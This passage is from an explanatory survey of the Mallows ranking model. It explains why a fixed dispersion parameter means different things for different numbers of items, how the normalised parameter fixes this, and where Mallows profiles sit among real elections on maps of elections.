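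The true ranking can also become ambiguous. In the example with x, y and z, the means give the order x y z, and for each pair, most customers agree with that order. But z comes first for about 31 percent of customers and y for only 7 percent, so plurality returns x z y no matter how many rankings it is given. This is an error if the true ranking is the order of the means, but not if it is the order of first choices. In a plain Mallows model, both orders equal the modal ranking, so the ambiguity doesn't arise.

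The generalised Mallows model has fewer drawbacks. It still allows exact sampling and has a known modal ranking, but the Kemeny ranking is no longer automatically the maximum-likelihood estimate, and sample-size results derived for a single phi do not carry over directly. An experimenter can still control the noise with a single parameter by fixing the ratios between the thetas, for instance at values fitted to real rankings, and multiplying all the thetas by a common factor.

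## Why the same dispersion value means different things for 10 and 100 items

A plain Mallows model has one noise parameter, phi or theta, which experimenters often keep fixed while they change the number of items. Boehmer and colleagues warn that this also changes how closely the rankings agree. They suspect that many experiments rest on two rarely stated assumptions. One is that a fixed phi gives structurally similar profiles for any number of items. The other is that evenly spaced phi values between 0 and 1 also spread the profiles evenly between identical and uniformly random rankings. They list studies by Meilă and colleagues, Ali and Meila, and Lu and Boutilier among those that kept phi fixed while changing the number of items.

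Both assumptions fail if agreement means the share of item pairs that a base ranking puts in the same order as the modal ranking.

### Linear growth against quadratic growth

In repeated insertion, the number of reversed pairs that a new item adds is on average always less than phi/(1 − phi), however long the list is. The expected distance for m items is therefore less than m × phi/(1 − phi), which grows in proportion to m. The number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2, grows roughly with the square of m. Dividing one by the other gives

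expected share of reversed pairs < 2 × phi / ((1 − phi) × (m − 1))

For any fixed phi below 1, the right-hand side shrinks to 0 as m grows, which disproves the first assumption. At phi = 0.8, the bound is 8/(m − 1), or 8.1 percent for 100 items. The exact formula for the expected distance gives these values at phi = 0.8:

| Items | Pairs | Expected number of reversed pairs | Share of pairs reversed |
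|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4.1 | 40.8% |
| 10 | 45 | 15.9 | 35.3% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 169.2 | 13.8% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 369.2 | 7.5% |

At phi = 0.8, going from 50 to 100 items adds 3,725 pairs, but on average only about 200 of them, or four per new item, are reversed relative to the central ranking. The share of reversed pairs therefore falls as the number of items grows. Uniformly random rankings reverse 50 percent of pairs on average, so the same phi produces fairly random rankings of five items but rankings of 100 items that closely match the central ranking.

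### Evenly spaced values of phi

The second assumption fails because the relation between phi and the share of reversed pairs is nonlinear, and increasingly so as items are added. *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2021) tabulates the phi needed for a given share. The halfway point between identical and random rankings, where a ranking reverses 25 percent of pairs, is at phi = 0.504 for five items and phi = 0.946 for 100. If an experimenter draws phi uniformly between 0 and 1, about half of the five-item profiles therefore fall on the more orderly side of that point, compared with 95 percent of the 100-item profiles. In about 85 percent of the 100-item profiles, the base rankings reverse fewer than one pair in ten on average.

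Evenly spaced phi values do little harm when there are very few items. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) simulates elections with five candidates at phi = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. These votes reverse 9, 25 and 41 percent of pairs on average, according to the expected-distance formula, which is a fairly even spread. With 100 candidates, the same three settings would give 0.5, 2.0 and 7.5 percent.

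### Setting the share of reversed pairs directly

The remedy is to choose the level of disagreement and have the software compute phi from it. Norm-phi is the expected distance divided by its value for uniformly random rankings, which equals twice the expected share of reversed pairs. At a norm-phi of 0.5, a base ranking reverses 25 percent of pairs on average, whatever the number of items.

There is a formula for norm-phi in terms of phi, but no known closed formula for the reverse. Boehmer and colleagues prove that the expected distance rises continuously with phi, so each norm-phi corresponds to exactly one phi, which a binary search can find. For ten items and a norm-phi of 0.5, the target distance is half of 22.5, or 11.25. The search begins in the middle of the range from 0 to 1:

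1. At phi = 0.5 the expected distance is 7.27, which is too low, so the answer lies between 0.5 and 1.
2. At phi = 0.75 it is 14.24, which is too high, so the answer lies between 0.5 and 0.75.
3. At phi = 0.625 it is 10.44, which is too low, so the answer lies between 0.625 and 0.75.

Each step halves the interval, and the search converges to 0.653. Twenty steps locate phi to within one part in a million. The experimenter then draws rankings by repeated insertion as usual, so the normalised model is still a Mallows model and differs only in how the noise level is chosen.

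The table converts three values of norm-phi, using figures from Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues.

| Norm-phi | Pairs reversed | phi, 5 items | phi, 10 items | phi, 20 items | phi, 50 items | phi, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.224 | 0.360 | 0.527 | 0.734 | 0.846 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.504 | 0.653 | 0.784 | 0.899 | 0.946 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 0.783 | 0.863 | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.982 |

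Their 2021 paper used a parameter called rel-phi, which is the share of reversed pairs, or half of norm-phi. A setting of 0.4 reverses 40 percent of pairs if it is rel-phi and 20 percent if it is norm-phi.

Boehmer and colleagues prove that for large m and a fixed norm-phi, 1 − phi shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so doubling the number of items roughly halves 1 − phi. Equivalently, m × theta approaches a constant. At a norm-phi of 0.5, m × theta is 4.3 for ten items and 5.6 for 100, and its limit is about 5.7. Vitelli and colleagues use the scale alpha, which equals m × theta, so under Kendall tau distance a fixed alpha keeps the share of reversed pairs roughly stable once there are a few dozen items.

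### Adding worse items or items of random quality

The two versions make different assumptions about new items. With phi fixed, going from 10 to 11 items adds an item at the end of the modal ranking that is worse than all the others. This does not change the distribution of the order of the first ten. With 100 items, most pairs are far apart in quality, so rankings seldom reverse them.

With norm-phi fixed, phi rises as items are added, so neighbouring items become harder to tell apart. Boehmer and colleagues suggest thinking of each new item as having random quality and falling somewhere among the others. They have no theorem for this picture, so they tested it by simulation. They drew profiles of 100 rankings over 200 items, deleted items at random until m remained, and compared the result with profiles drawn directly for m items. The plurality winner had nearly the same number of first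 places in both kinds of profile when norm-phi was fixed, but the numbers differed widely when phi was fixed. Other properties, such as the plurality winner's average position, followed the same pattern.

The effect of random deletion on the share of reversed pairs can be worked out without simulation. Every pair is equally likely to survive, so the expected share stays the same. Rankings of 100 items at phi = 0.8 reverse 7.5 percent of pairs on average, and so do their restrictions to ten random items. Drawing ten-item rankings with that much disagreement directly requires a phi of about 0.29. Keeping the top ten items of the modal ranking, rather than ten random ones, raises the share to 35.3 percent, the value for ten items at phi = 0.8.

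### What each version keeps stable

Some properties of the model change with the number of items whether we fix phi or norm-phi. The table compares ten items at phi = 0.653, where norm-phi is 0.5, with 100 items at the same phi and 100 items at the same norm-phi.

| Property | 10 items | 100 items, same phi | 100 items, same norm-phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs reversed | 25% | 3.6% | 25% |
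| Chance that the top item comes first | 35% | 35% | 5% |
| Chance that the top item precedes the second | 60% | 60% | 51% |
| Average position of the top item | 2.7 | 2.9 | 18 |
| Chance that the top item precedes the bottom one | 94% | over 99.9% | 98% |

A fixed phi preserves what happens at particular places in the modal ranking, such as how often the best item comes first or beats the runner-up, while a fixed norm-phi preserves relative quantities, such as how far down the list an item falls on average. For example, an average position of 2.7 among ten items and one of 18 among 100 are both a little less than a fifth of the way down.

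Boehmer and colleagues turn this contrast into a theorem about properties that always rise or always fall with phi. They rescale each of these properties to run from 0 to 1. A version of the model covers a property if, as m grows, each noise setting gives a different limit and these limits fill the whole range. It cannot distinguish the property if all settings between the two extremes give the same limit. They prove that if either the classic or the normalised version covers one of these properties, the other version cannot distinguish it.

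For any fixed norm-phi above 0, the corresponding phi approaches 1 as the number of items m grows, so it eventually exceeds every fixed phi below 1. Even phi = 0.99, which looks almost random, produces less disagreement than a norm-phi of 0.01 once there are more than about 40,000 items. Therefore, if norm-phi covers a property, that property must approach its value for identical rankings under every fixed phi below 1. Similarly, if phi covers a property, that property must approach its value for random rankings under every fixed norm-phi above 0.

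The chance that a voting rule elects the top item of the modal ranking is harder to analyse, so Boehmer and colleagues simulated it for plurality, Borda and the Condorcet criterion, which requires the winner to beat every other item head to head. In all three cases, as the number of items, m, grew, the chance stayed roughly constant at a fixed phi and fell at a fixed norm-phi.

When phi is fixed, the number of rankings that majority-based rules need grows only with the logarithm of m, because the expected margin between neighbours stays the same. When norm-phi is fixed, that margin shrinks in proportion to 1/m, and the number needed grows roughly as m² × ln m. By the Hoeffding calculation used earlier, about 310 rankings of ten items at phi = 0.653 are enough for a 95 percent chance of exact recovery. For 100 items, the calculation gives about 520 rankings at the same phi and about 30,000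 at the same norm-phi. A claim that a method scales well to more items therefore depends on which parameter the experimenter held fixed.

### Football, Spotify and the Tour de France

Which version is more realistic is an empirical question. Boehmer and colleagues looked for real profiles from a common source that differ widely in their number of items, and chose three datasets:

- **American college football.** Each profile contains the rankings that media outlets published in one week. Some outlets rank only the teams of the upper division, the FBS, and others also rank the lower division, the FCS.
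- **Spotify.** Each profile covers one country and one month, with a ranking of the most popular songs for each day.
- **Tour de France.** Each profile is one edition of the race, and each stage supplies a ranking of the cyclists.

Real data have no known modal ranking, and finding a Kemeny ranking to use instead is NP-hard. Boehmer and colleagues therefore used a measure that is faster to compute. It compares how often each item occupies each position with the same frequencies in a profile of identical rankings. The result is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for maximally mixed ones.

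As the number of items changed, this measure stayed about the same in all three datasets. In the Mallows model, it also stays about the same at a fixed norm-phi, but at a fixed phi it falls towards 0 as the number of items grows.

Boehmer and colleagues estimate a phi of around 0.6 for Spotify profiles with 50 to 60 songs and around 0.8 for those with 160. By the expected-distance formula, these estimates imply nearly the same share of reversed pairs, 5.2 percent for phi = 0.6 with 55 songs and 4.8 percent for phi = 0.8 with 160, so the higher phi does not indicate that longer charts are more volatile. Simulating 160 songs with the phi estimated from the short charts would reverse only 1.8 percent of pairs.

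One weakness of the Spotify evidence is that the number of songs depends on how much the chart moves. Boehmer and colleagues kept only the songs that appeared every day of the month, so a volatile chart leaves fewer of them. The football data allow a cleaner comparison, because we can delete the lower-division teams from the lists of outlets that rank both divisions. The table gives averages over the weekly profiles.

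| Property of the plurality winner | FBS-only outlets (118–132 teams) | Outlets ranking both, FBS teams only | Outlets ranking both, all teams (239–258) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first places | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Relative average position | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Also the Borda winner | 85% | 85% | 60% |
| Also the Condorcet winner | 91% | 91% | 72% |

The winner's relative position, which the normalised model keeps stable, barely changes when the number of teams doubles. The other three quantities, which the classic model keeps stable, all fall. The middle column is close to the left one, so the change comes from the extra teams rather than a difference between the two groups of outlets.

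The drop in first places is odd, though. Deleting the lower-division teams can give an upper-division team more first places only in rankings where a lower-division team had been ranked first. A fall from 0.63 to 0.49 implies that this happened in at least one ranking in seven on average. Some outlets may have combined the two divisions in an unusual way, in which case part of the football evidence for the normalised model comes from how the outlets built their lists.

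### A 2014 comparison at 10 and 20 items

Boehmer and colleagues use an earlier experiment to show how a fixed phi can mislead. *Preference-Based Rank Elicitation using Statistical Models* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and Szörényi, 2014) presents an algorithm for finding the modal ranking from pairwise comparisons requested one at a time. The algorithm uses merge sort, which combines short sorted lists into longer ones, and repeats each comparison until the result is statistically clear. The rival method collects comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and computes a maximum-likelihood estimate.

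With ten items, the sorting algorithm did better at low phi, and its rival needed fewer comparisons at high phi. Busa-Fekete and colleagues then repeated the test with 20 items and the same four values of phi, and described their algorithm's advantage as "even more pronounced". But the expected distance from the central ranking depends on the number of items as well as phi, so it had changed too.

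| phi | Pairs reversed, 10 items | Pairs reversed, 20 items | phi that would match the ten-item share at 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 7.8% | 4.1% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 16.2% | 9.1% | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 28.1% | 18.5% | 0.82 |

At every setting, the 20-item rankings agree more closely than the ten-item ones, and the sorting algorithm had already done well on rankings that agree closely. The larger advantage could come from the number of items or from the easier data, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

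A made-up example shows how such a trend can appear when none exists. Suppose algorithm A beats algorithm B whenever rankings reverse fewer than 12 percent of pairs, regardless of the number of items. A then wins at any phi below about 0.41 with 10 items and below about 0.58 with 20. A tester who compares results at equal phi would conclude that A scales better, although the number of items affects neither algorithm.

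The 2014 experiment has a partial defence, which Boehmer and colleagues do not discuss. It measured success by exact recovery of the modal ranking, and the hardest part of that is ordering neighbours. A single comparison puts two neighbours in the right order with probability 1/(1 + phi), which does not depend on m, so fixing phi holds one relevant kind of difficulty constant. Sorting can also be expected to gain from extra items. Merge sort has to settle at most 26 of the 45 pairs among ten items and at most 70 of the 190 pairs among 20, so it can skip a larger share of the pairs with 20 items, while the rival keeps sampling from all of them.

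Matching the share of reversed pairs would make neighbouring items much harder to order in the 20-item test. Raising phi from 0.5 to 0.66 lowers the chance of a correct answer about neighbours from 67 to 60 percent, so a method needs roughly 2.6 times as many answers to determine their order. Running the 20-item test at both values would show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of phi.

### Comparing groups and estimates

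The same problem affects comparisons between estimated values of phi. Boehmer and colleagues imagine a company that asks people to rank 5 conventional advertisements and 25 provocative ones. The company estimates phi = 0.5 for the conventional advertisements and 0.9 for the provocative ones, and concludes that opinions on the provocative ones vary more. Boehmer and colleagues call this conclusion questionable. It holds for these numbers, because the rankings reverse 25 percent of pairs for the conventional advertisements and 35 percent for the provocative ones, but the gap is much smaller than the values of phi suggest. If the second estimate had been 0.75, the same reasoning would have given the wrong answer, because the rankings of the provocative advertisements would have reversed only 19 percent of pairs.

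The effect is stronger in mixtures of Mallows models. If two groups of voters have random modal rankings, those rankings disagree on about half of all pairs, however many items there are. At phi = 0.8, voters depart from their own group's modal ranking on 35 percent of pairs with ten items but on only 7.5 percent with 100. The groups therefore overlap heavily with ten items and are easy to tell apart with 100, so a clustering method would seem to improve as items are added.

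### Where the classic version fits better

Boehmer and colleagues generally recommend the normalised model, but they concede that the classic one may suit some data. Their example is a website's list of the best smartphones. If the list grows from ten phones to 20, the added phones are probably worse than the original ten and should not make the order of those ten noisier. The classic model behaves this way at a fixed phi. They present the example as plausible but do not test it on data. The football rankings behaved more like the normalised model, although they ought to resemble the smartphone list because the added teams come from a lower division.

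For a specific application, they advise checking how agreement depends on the number of items in the available data. When an experiment uses only one number of items, the two versions can generate the same profiles. The choice between them then affects only which noise levels the experimenter tests and whether the results carry over to other numbers of items.

### Consensus labels in different studies

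Terms such as "strong consensus" cause similar confusion because studies use them for values of theta or phi that are not comparable. The table shows Ali and Meila's comparison of Kemeny algorithms alongside the fair-aggregation experiments of Cachel and colleagues.

| Study | Items | theta | Description of the setting | Pairs reversed | Norm-phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and Meila | 10 | 0.1 | Strong consensus | 43.1% | 0.86 |
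| Ali and Meila | 50 | 0.1 | Strong consensus | 26.1% | 0.52 |
| Cachel and colleagues | 90 | 0.2 | Lowest of four consensus levels | 9.2% | 0.18 |
| Cachel and colleagues | 90 | 0.8 | Highest of four consensus levels | 1.8% | 0.04 |

In the experiments of Cachel and colleagues, the lowest consensus level (theta = 0.2, 90 items) has about a third the share of reversed pairs of a setting that Ali and Meila describe as strong consensus (theta = 0.1, 50 items). Comparing theta alone would understate this difference, because the number of items also rises from 50 to 90. The "low consensus" findings of Cachel and colleagues are therefore not evidence about rankings as noisy as the ones Ali and Meila call strong consensus.

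The parameter's name can add to the confusion. Phung and Hamel write theta for the quantity that most authors call phi, so their theta of 0.9 is almost the same setting as Ali and Meila's theta of 0.1.

Both versions of the model remain in use. *Nearly Group-Separable Elections* (2026) generates its test elections with the normalised one. *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (2025) runs both with the same five dispersion values, from 0.2 to 1, and describes the normalised model as well suited to experiments that vary the number of candidates. *Map of Elections* (2024) finds that as the number of candidates rises from 10 to 20 to 40, classic profiles move towards full agreement while normalised ones stay where they were.

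Experimenters can also download profiles of both kinds from the public dataset *Profiles of rankings by the Mallows model* (2025). Its current version, from October 2025, covers 3 to 30 items, 10 to 1,000 voters and 13 dispersion values from 0.1 to 1, with 1,000 classic and 1,000 normalised profiles for each combination. The files store each ranking relative to the modal ranking, so users can choose any modal ranking when they load the data. The classic and normalised halves use the same dispersion values, so it is essential to report which half an experiment used. With 30 items, a dispersion of 0.7 reverses 13 percent of pairs in the classic half and 35 percent in the normalised half.

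## Where Mallows profiles lie among real elections

Norm-phi makes profiles with different numbers of items comparable, but experimenters also need to know which values occur in practice and whether real profiles resemble Mallows profiles at any value. Researchers study both questions with a map of elections, which shows each profile as a point and places profiles with a similar structure close together. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the method.

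### A distance that ignores names

Two elections usually have different candidates and voters, so a comparison between them has to ignore names. In an example from *Map of Elections*, Szufa's doctoral thesis, three children rank a pig, a snail and a rabbit, and three adults rank pizza, salad and risotto. If we rename the pig as pizza, the snail as salad and the rabbit as risotto, the same three rankings appear in both profiles, so the distance between them should be zero.

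The most precise measure of distance between two profiles pairs the candidates of one with those of the other, and likewise the voters, to minimize the total Kendall tau distance between paired rankings. Finding the best pairing is NP-hard. Computing a map of profiles with 10 candidates and 50 voters took several weeks on a powerful computing cluster, so *Drawing a Map of Elections* uses a faster measure, the positionwise distance.

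The positionwise distance compares two profiles by their frequency matrices, which record how often each candidate occupies each position. The distance between two candidates is the smallest amount of movement that turns one's frequencies into the other's, where each share moved is multiplied by the number of positions it moves. The candidates of the two profiles are matched to make the sum of these distances as small as possible, and the sum is divided by (m² − 1)/3, its largest possible value for m candidates.

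For example, everyone might submit a b c in one profile, while all six rankings are equally common in another. Item a is always first in the first profile and appears in each position in a third of the rankings in the second. Moving one third by one place and another third by two places contributes 1 to the total. Item b adds 2/3 and item c adds 1, for a total of 8/3. This is the maximum for three items, so the normalized distance is 1.

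The positionwise distance is fast to compute, but it can miss differences between profiles. A profile with the rankings a b c d, a c b d and d b c a places each candidate in each position as often as a profile with a b c d twice and d c b a once, so the positionwise distance between them is zero. Yet the three voters in the first profile all have different rankings, while two of the voters in the second have the same one. On a test set of 340 varied profiles, the correlation between the two distances was 0.745.

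### From distances to a map

An embedding algorithm takes the computed distance between every two profiles and places the profiles as points on a plane, so that the distances between points approximate the computed ones. Szufa and colleagues use an algorithm that treats each pair of points as joined by a spring whose resting length is the computed distance, and moves the points to reduce the tension. A plane cannot reproduce every distance exactly, but on their main map of 480 synthetic profiles, the distances between points had a correlation of 0.98 with the computed ones.

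The map includes four reference profiles because its directions have no inherent meaning. The distances in the table are limits as the number of candidates grows.

| Reference profile | Rankings | Distance from identity | Distance from uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | All the same | 0 | 1 |
| Uniformity | Every possible ranking equally often | 1 | 0 |
| Antagonism | Half in one order, half in the exact reverse | 0.75 | 0.5 |
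| Stratification | The same half of the candidates always on top, with random order within each half | 0.5 | 0.75 |

### Why Mallows profiles form a line

Because the distance ignores the items' names, the modal ranking does not affect where a Mallows profile lies. For a given number of items, the position depends only on phi, and it moves along a single path from identity at phi = 0 to uniformity at phi = 1. Random sampling scatters the profiles in a narrow band around this path.

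With three items and phi = 0.5, item a is first with probability 0.571, second with 0.286 and third with 0.143. Moving all of item a's probability to first place adds 0.571 to the distance from identity. The other two items add the same amount, so the total is 1.714 out of 2.667, or 0.64. The distance from uniformity is 0.36. These two distances add up to exactly 1, so the profile lies on the shortest route between identity and uniformity. The distances for antagonism add up to 1.25, so it lies off this route. With more items, the Mallows path is not perfectly straight, but a profile with a norm-phi of 0.5 still lies close to the middle.

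Other models cover areas that this path misses. The urn model starts with one copy of each of the m! possible rankings. Each voter draws a ranking, then returns it to the urn with alpha × m! extra copies. At alpha = 0.5, the second voter repeats the first voter's ranking about a third of the time. This produces blocs of voters with identical ballots, and the blocs' rankings are unrelated to each other. As alpha increases, urn profiles also move from uniformity to identity, but along a different path.

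Euclidean models place voters and candidates at random points on a line, in a square or in a higher-dimensional space, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. On a line, which represents left-right politics, no voter ranks the middle of three candidates last. A Mallows model cannot reproduce this pattern, because the share of voters who rank the middle candidate last is above zero at every phi greater than 0. Even if that candidate is first in the modal ranking, the share is 14 percent at phi = 0.5.

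### How close real elections come

Szufa and colleagues added real elections to the map from eleven datasets. These cover politics (including council elections in Glasgow and Aspen), sports (from cycling to figure skating) and surveys (including the sushi rankings). For each dataset, they completed partial ballots, kept the ten candidates with the best average positions, and made 15 profiles by drawing 100 ballots with replacement for each. They then searched for the norm-phi value in each category whose Mallows profiles were closest, on average, to that category's real profiles.

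| Real profiles | Number | Best norm-phi | Pairs reversed at that value | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 60 | 0.750 | 37.5% | 0.15 |
| Sport | 60 | 0.534 | 26.7% | 0.27 |
| Survey | 45 | 0.730 | 36.5% | 0.20 |
| All | 165 | 0.700 | 35% | 0.22 |

The Mallows path passes through the real profiles, while urn profiles are on average further from them. All the real profiles except several from sports are closer to uniformity than to identity. Szufa and colleagues recommend a norm-phi between 0.7 and 0.8 for profiles that resemble typical real elections, and between 0.5 and 0.8 to capture their variety. The fair-aggregation tests in *MANI-Rank* have norm-phi values between 0.04 and 0.18, far below both ranges.

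A single norm-phi cannot fit every election in a category, which accounts for some of the distances in the table. Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022), in *Expected Frequency Matrices of Elections*, fitted each of the same 165 profiles separately. They worked out how to compute a Mallows model's expected frequency matrix exactly, so the model side of their comparison has no sampling noise. They also fitted two models that draw a ranking from a left-right axis and then add Mallows noise to it.

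The average distance from a real profile to the nearest of the three models was 0.14. For comparison, 100 uniformly random rankings of ten candidates are on average 0.09 away from the model that generated them. Only 20 of the 165 profiles were closer to a left-right model than to a Mallows model, and using Mallows models alone would have raised the average distance by 0.0007. By this measure, the Mallows model covers real elections well.

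Boehmer and colleagues also found profiles that no model fitted, including one from figure skating at a distance of 0.32. This is probably partly because each competition had only nine judges, so the 100 sampled ballots are copies of at most nine rankings. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of independent rankings, so nine uniformly random rankings would be about 0.3 from uniformity. Judges who largely agree produce less noise, but some of the sports profiles would look irregular even if a Mallows model had generated them.

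### What the frequencies hide

A profile's closeness to the Mallows path on the map is weaker evidence for the model than a good fit to the rankings themselves. The sushi profiles, for example, lie near the path, among the political profiles, but the model mispredicts the share of people who prefer one sushi to the other in individual pairs.

The problem is worst near uniformity. *Properties of Position Matrices and Their Elections* (2023) generated pairs of profiles with identical frequencies and compared them using the more precise distance. For about half of the frequency matrices tested, all of them close to uniformity, some pairs differed by more than 20 percent of the maximum distance. One real profile, from a survey about cities, is 0.06 from a Mallows model with a norm-phi of 0.93, which is almost random. It is also 0.06 from both left-right models, so one can't tell from the frequencies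 whether the voters share any structure. Respondents in that survey ranked only their six favourite cities, and much of the randomness came from filling in the rest.

Position frequencies also don't capture party loyalty. Duchin and Tapp (2026), in *An autocomplete model for elections*, studied 1,070 Scottish local elections and built one ballot generator from position frequencies alone. In the Edinburgh ward of Pentland Hills, one Conservative candidate was often first and one Scottish National Party candidate was often second, but not on the same ballots. The generator predicted about 236 ballots listing just those two, in that order, while the real election had none.

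Most Scottish voters also leave some candidates unranked. Only about 11.6 percent of the ballots were complete, whereas a standard Mallows model produces only complete rankings. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2026) avoids filling in missing ranks by describing each profile with three numbers. Agreement is high when, for most pairs of candidates, either a clear majority prefers one or most voters rank neither. Diversity is high when many voters are far from even the nearest of five representative rankings. Polarisation is high when two representative rankings describe the voters much better than one does.

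Their map covers a large part of PrefLib without preprocessing, including profiles with 3 to about 2,600 candidates. Most of these profiles lie between Mallows profiles with a norm-phi of 0.2 to 0.7, urn profiles and Euclidean ones. One area contains many real profiles but none from the models tested. The lower norm-phi range may partly reflect the treatment of missing ranks. A pair of candidates whom most voters leave unranked now counts towards agreement, whereas filling in the missing ranks at random had made it count towards disagreement.

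The area around antagonism is almost empty on both maps, so few electorates divide into two camps that rank all the candidates in opposite orders. Voters can still be polarised in other ways. If half the voters rank ten candidates a, b, c and so on, and the other half swap only a and b, the electorate is evenly split over who should win, but its positionwise distance from identity is only 1/33, or about 0.03.

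### Mixtures with two or more modal rankings

An experimenter can create camps of voters by mixing Mallows models. Each voter joins a camp at random, with fixed probabilities, and then draws a ranking from that camp's model, which has its own modal ranking and phi. Sampling is as fast as from a single model, but Duchin and Tapp note that learning a mixture's modal rankings from data takes a lot of computation.

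The extreme case combines a modal ranking with its reverse. Take ten voters without noise, five with a b c and five with c b a:

| Possible consensus | Distance from a b c | Distance from c b a | Total for ten voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b c | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| a c b | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| b a c | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| b c a | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| c a b | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| c b a | 3 | 0 | 15 |

All six are Kemeny rankings, a problem Ali and Meila warned of for evenly opposed camps. With equal noise added to both camps, the expected vote on every pair is still an even split, so a larger sample doesn't help. A uniform profile gives the same ties, so here too the factions can't be detected from pairwise votes.

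If the camps are unequal, the Kemeny ranking follows the larger one. With six voters for a b c and four for c b a, the total distance is 12 for a b c and 18 for its reverse, so four voters get the reverse of their ranking. Noise makes even the larger camp's ranking hard to recover. If that camp has a share p of the voters and both camps have the same phi, the expected margin on every pair is 2p − 1 times what it would be with one camp. By the earlier Hoeffding calculation, a majority-based rule then needs 1/(2p − 1)² times as many rankings, which is 25 times as many for a 60–40 split.

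Boehmer and colleagues fitted such mixtures to the 165 real profiles. The average distance fell by only about 0.02, and for most profiles the best-fitting share for the reversed camp was zero or close to it. This is some evidence against opposed camps, but position frequencies are poor at detecting opposed camps when their rankings are noisy. With three items and phi = 0.5 in both camps, the expected frequencies are only 0.07 from uniformity, while 100 uniformly random rankings of three items would typically be about 0.08 away by chance.

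### What experimenters use

*Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) reviewed papers from three leading AI conferences up to 2023 and found 130 with experiments on ranked ballots. Many used more than one data source.

| Model | Share of the 130 papers |
|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 54.6% |
| Mallows | 28.5% |
| Euclidean | 20% |
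| Urn | 15.3% |
| Single-peaked (left-right axis) | 9.2% |

Only synthetic data was used in 62.3 percent of cases. This figure seems to be reported as a share of the 211 experiments in these papers, but it matches 81 of the 130 papers. In 16.2 percent of the papers, the only data came from impartial culture, which produces highly unrealistic rankings. Impartial culture was even more common in experiments where a few sources rank many items and the goal is to find an objective order. Boehmer and colleagues call the Mallows model a natural choice for that task but found that researchers rarely used it.

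They recommend using several data sources and keeping impartial culture as a common yardstick. To imitate a known kind of election, they advise choosing models that produce similar profiles. For realistic data in general, they suggest Mallows models, urn models with a fairly low alpha, and Euclidean models with at least two dimensions, such as a five-dimensional cube.

Experiments meant to show how a method behaves across all kinds of profiles should also include structures that hardly ever occur in practice. For example, Szufa and colleagues timed their solver for Dodgson's rule, which picks the candidate who needs the fewest swaps in voters' rankings to beat every other candidate head to head. The solver took a similar time on most models but much longer on one highly artificial type of profile. Tests on Mallows data would not have revealed this difficulty.

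For realistic data, the 2026 work by Faliszewski and colleagues supports more specific settings: a norm-phi of 0.2 to 0.7 in the Mallows model, an alpha of 0.2 to 0.5 in the urn model, and 2 to 10 dimensions in Euclidean models.

Duchin and Tapp instead train a generator on real ballots. It records how often each candidate directly follows another and how often a ballot ends after each candidate, then builds new ballots one name at a time. They trained it on a fifth of the ballots from each of 282 Scottish elections with seven candidates. Its ballot types covered the remaining ballots about as well as resampling the training ballots did, and it produced new types at a realistic rate. They did not compare it with a fitted Mallows model. The generator has no modal ranking, so researchers can use it to test whether a method works on realistic ballots but not whether the method recovers a true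 order.
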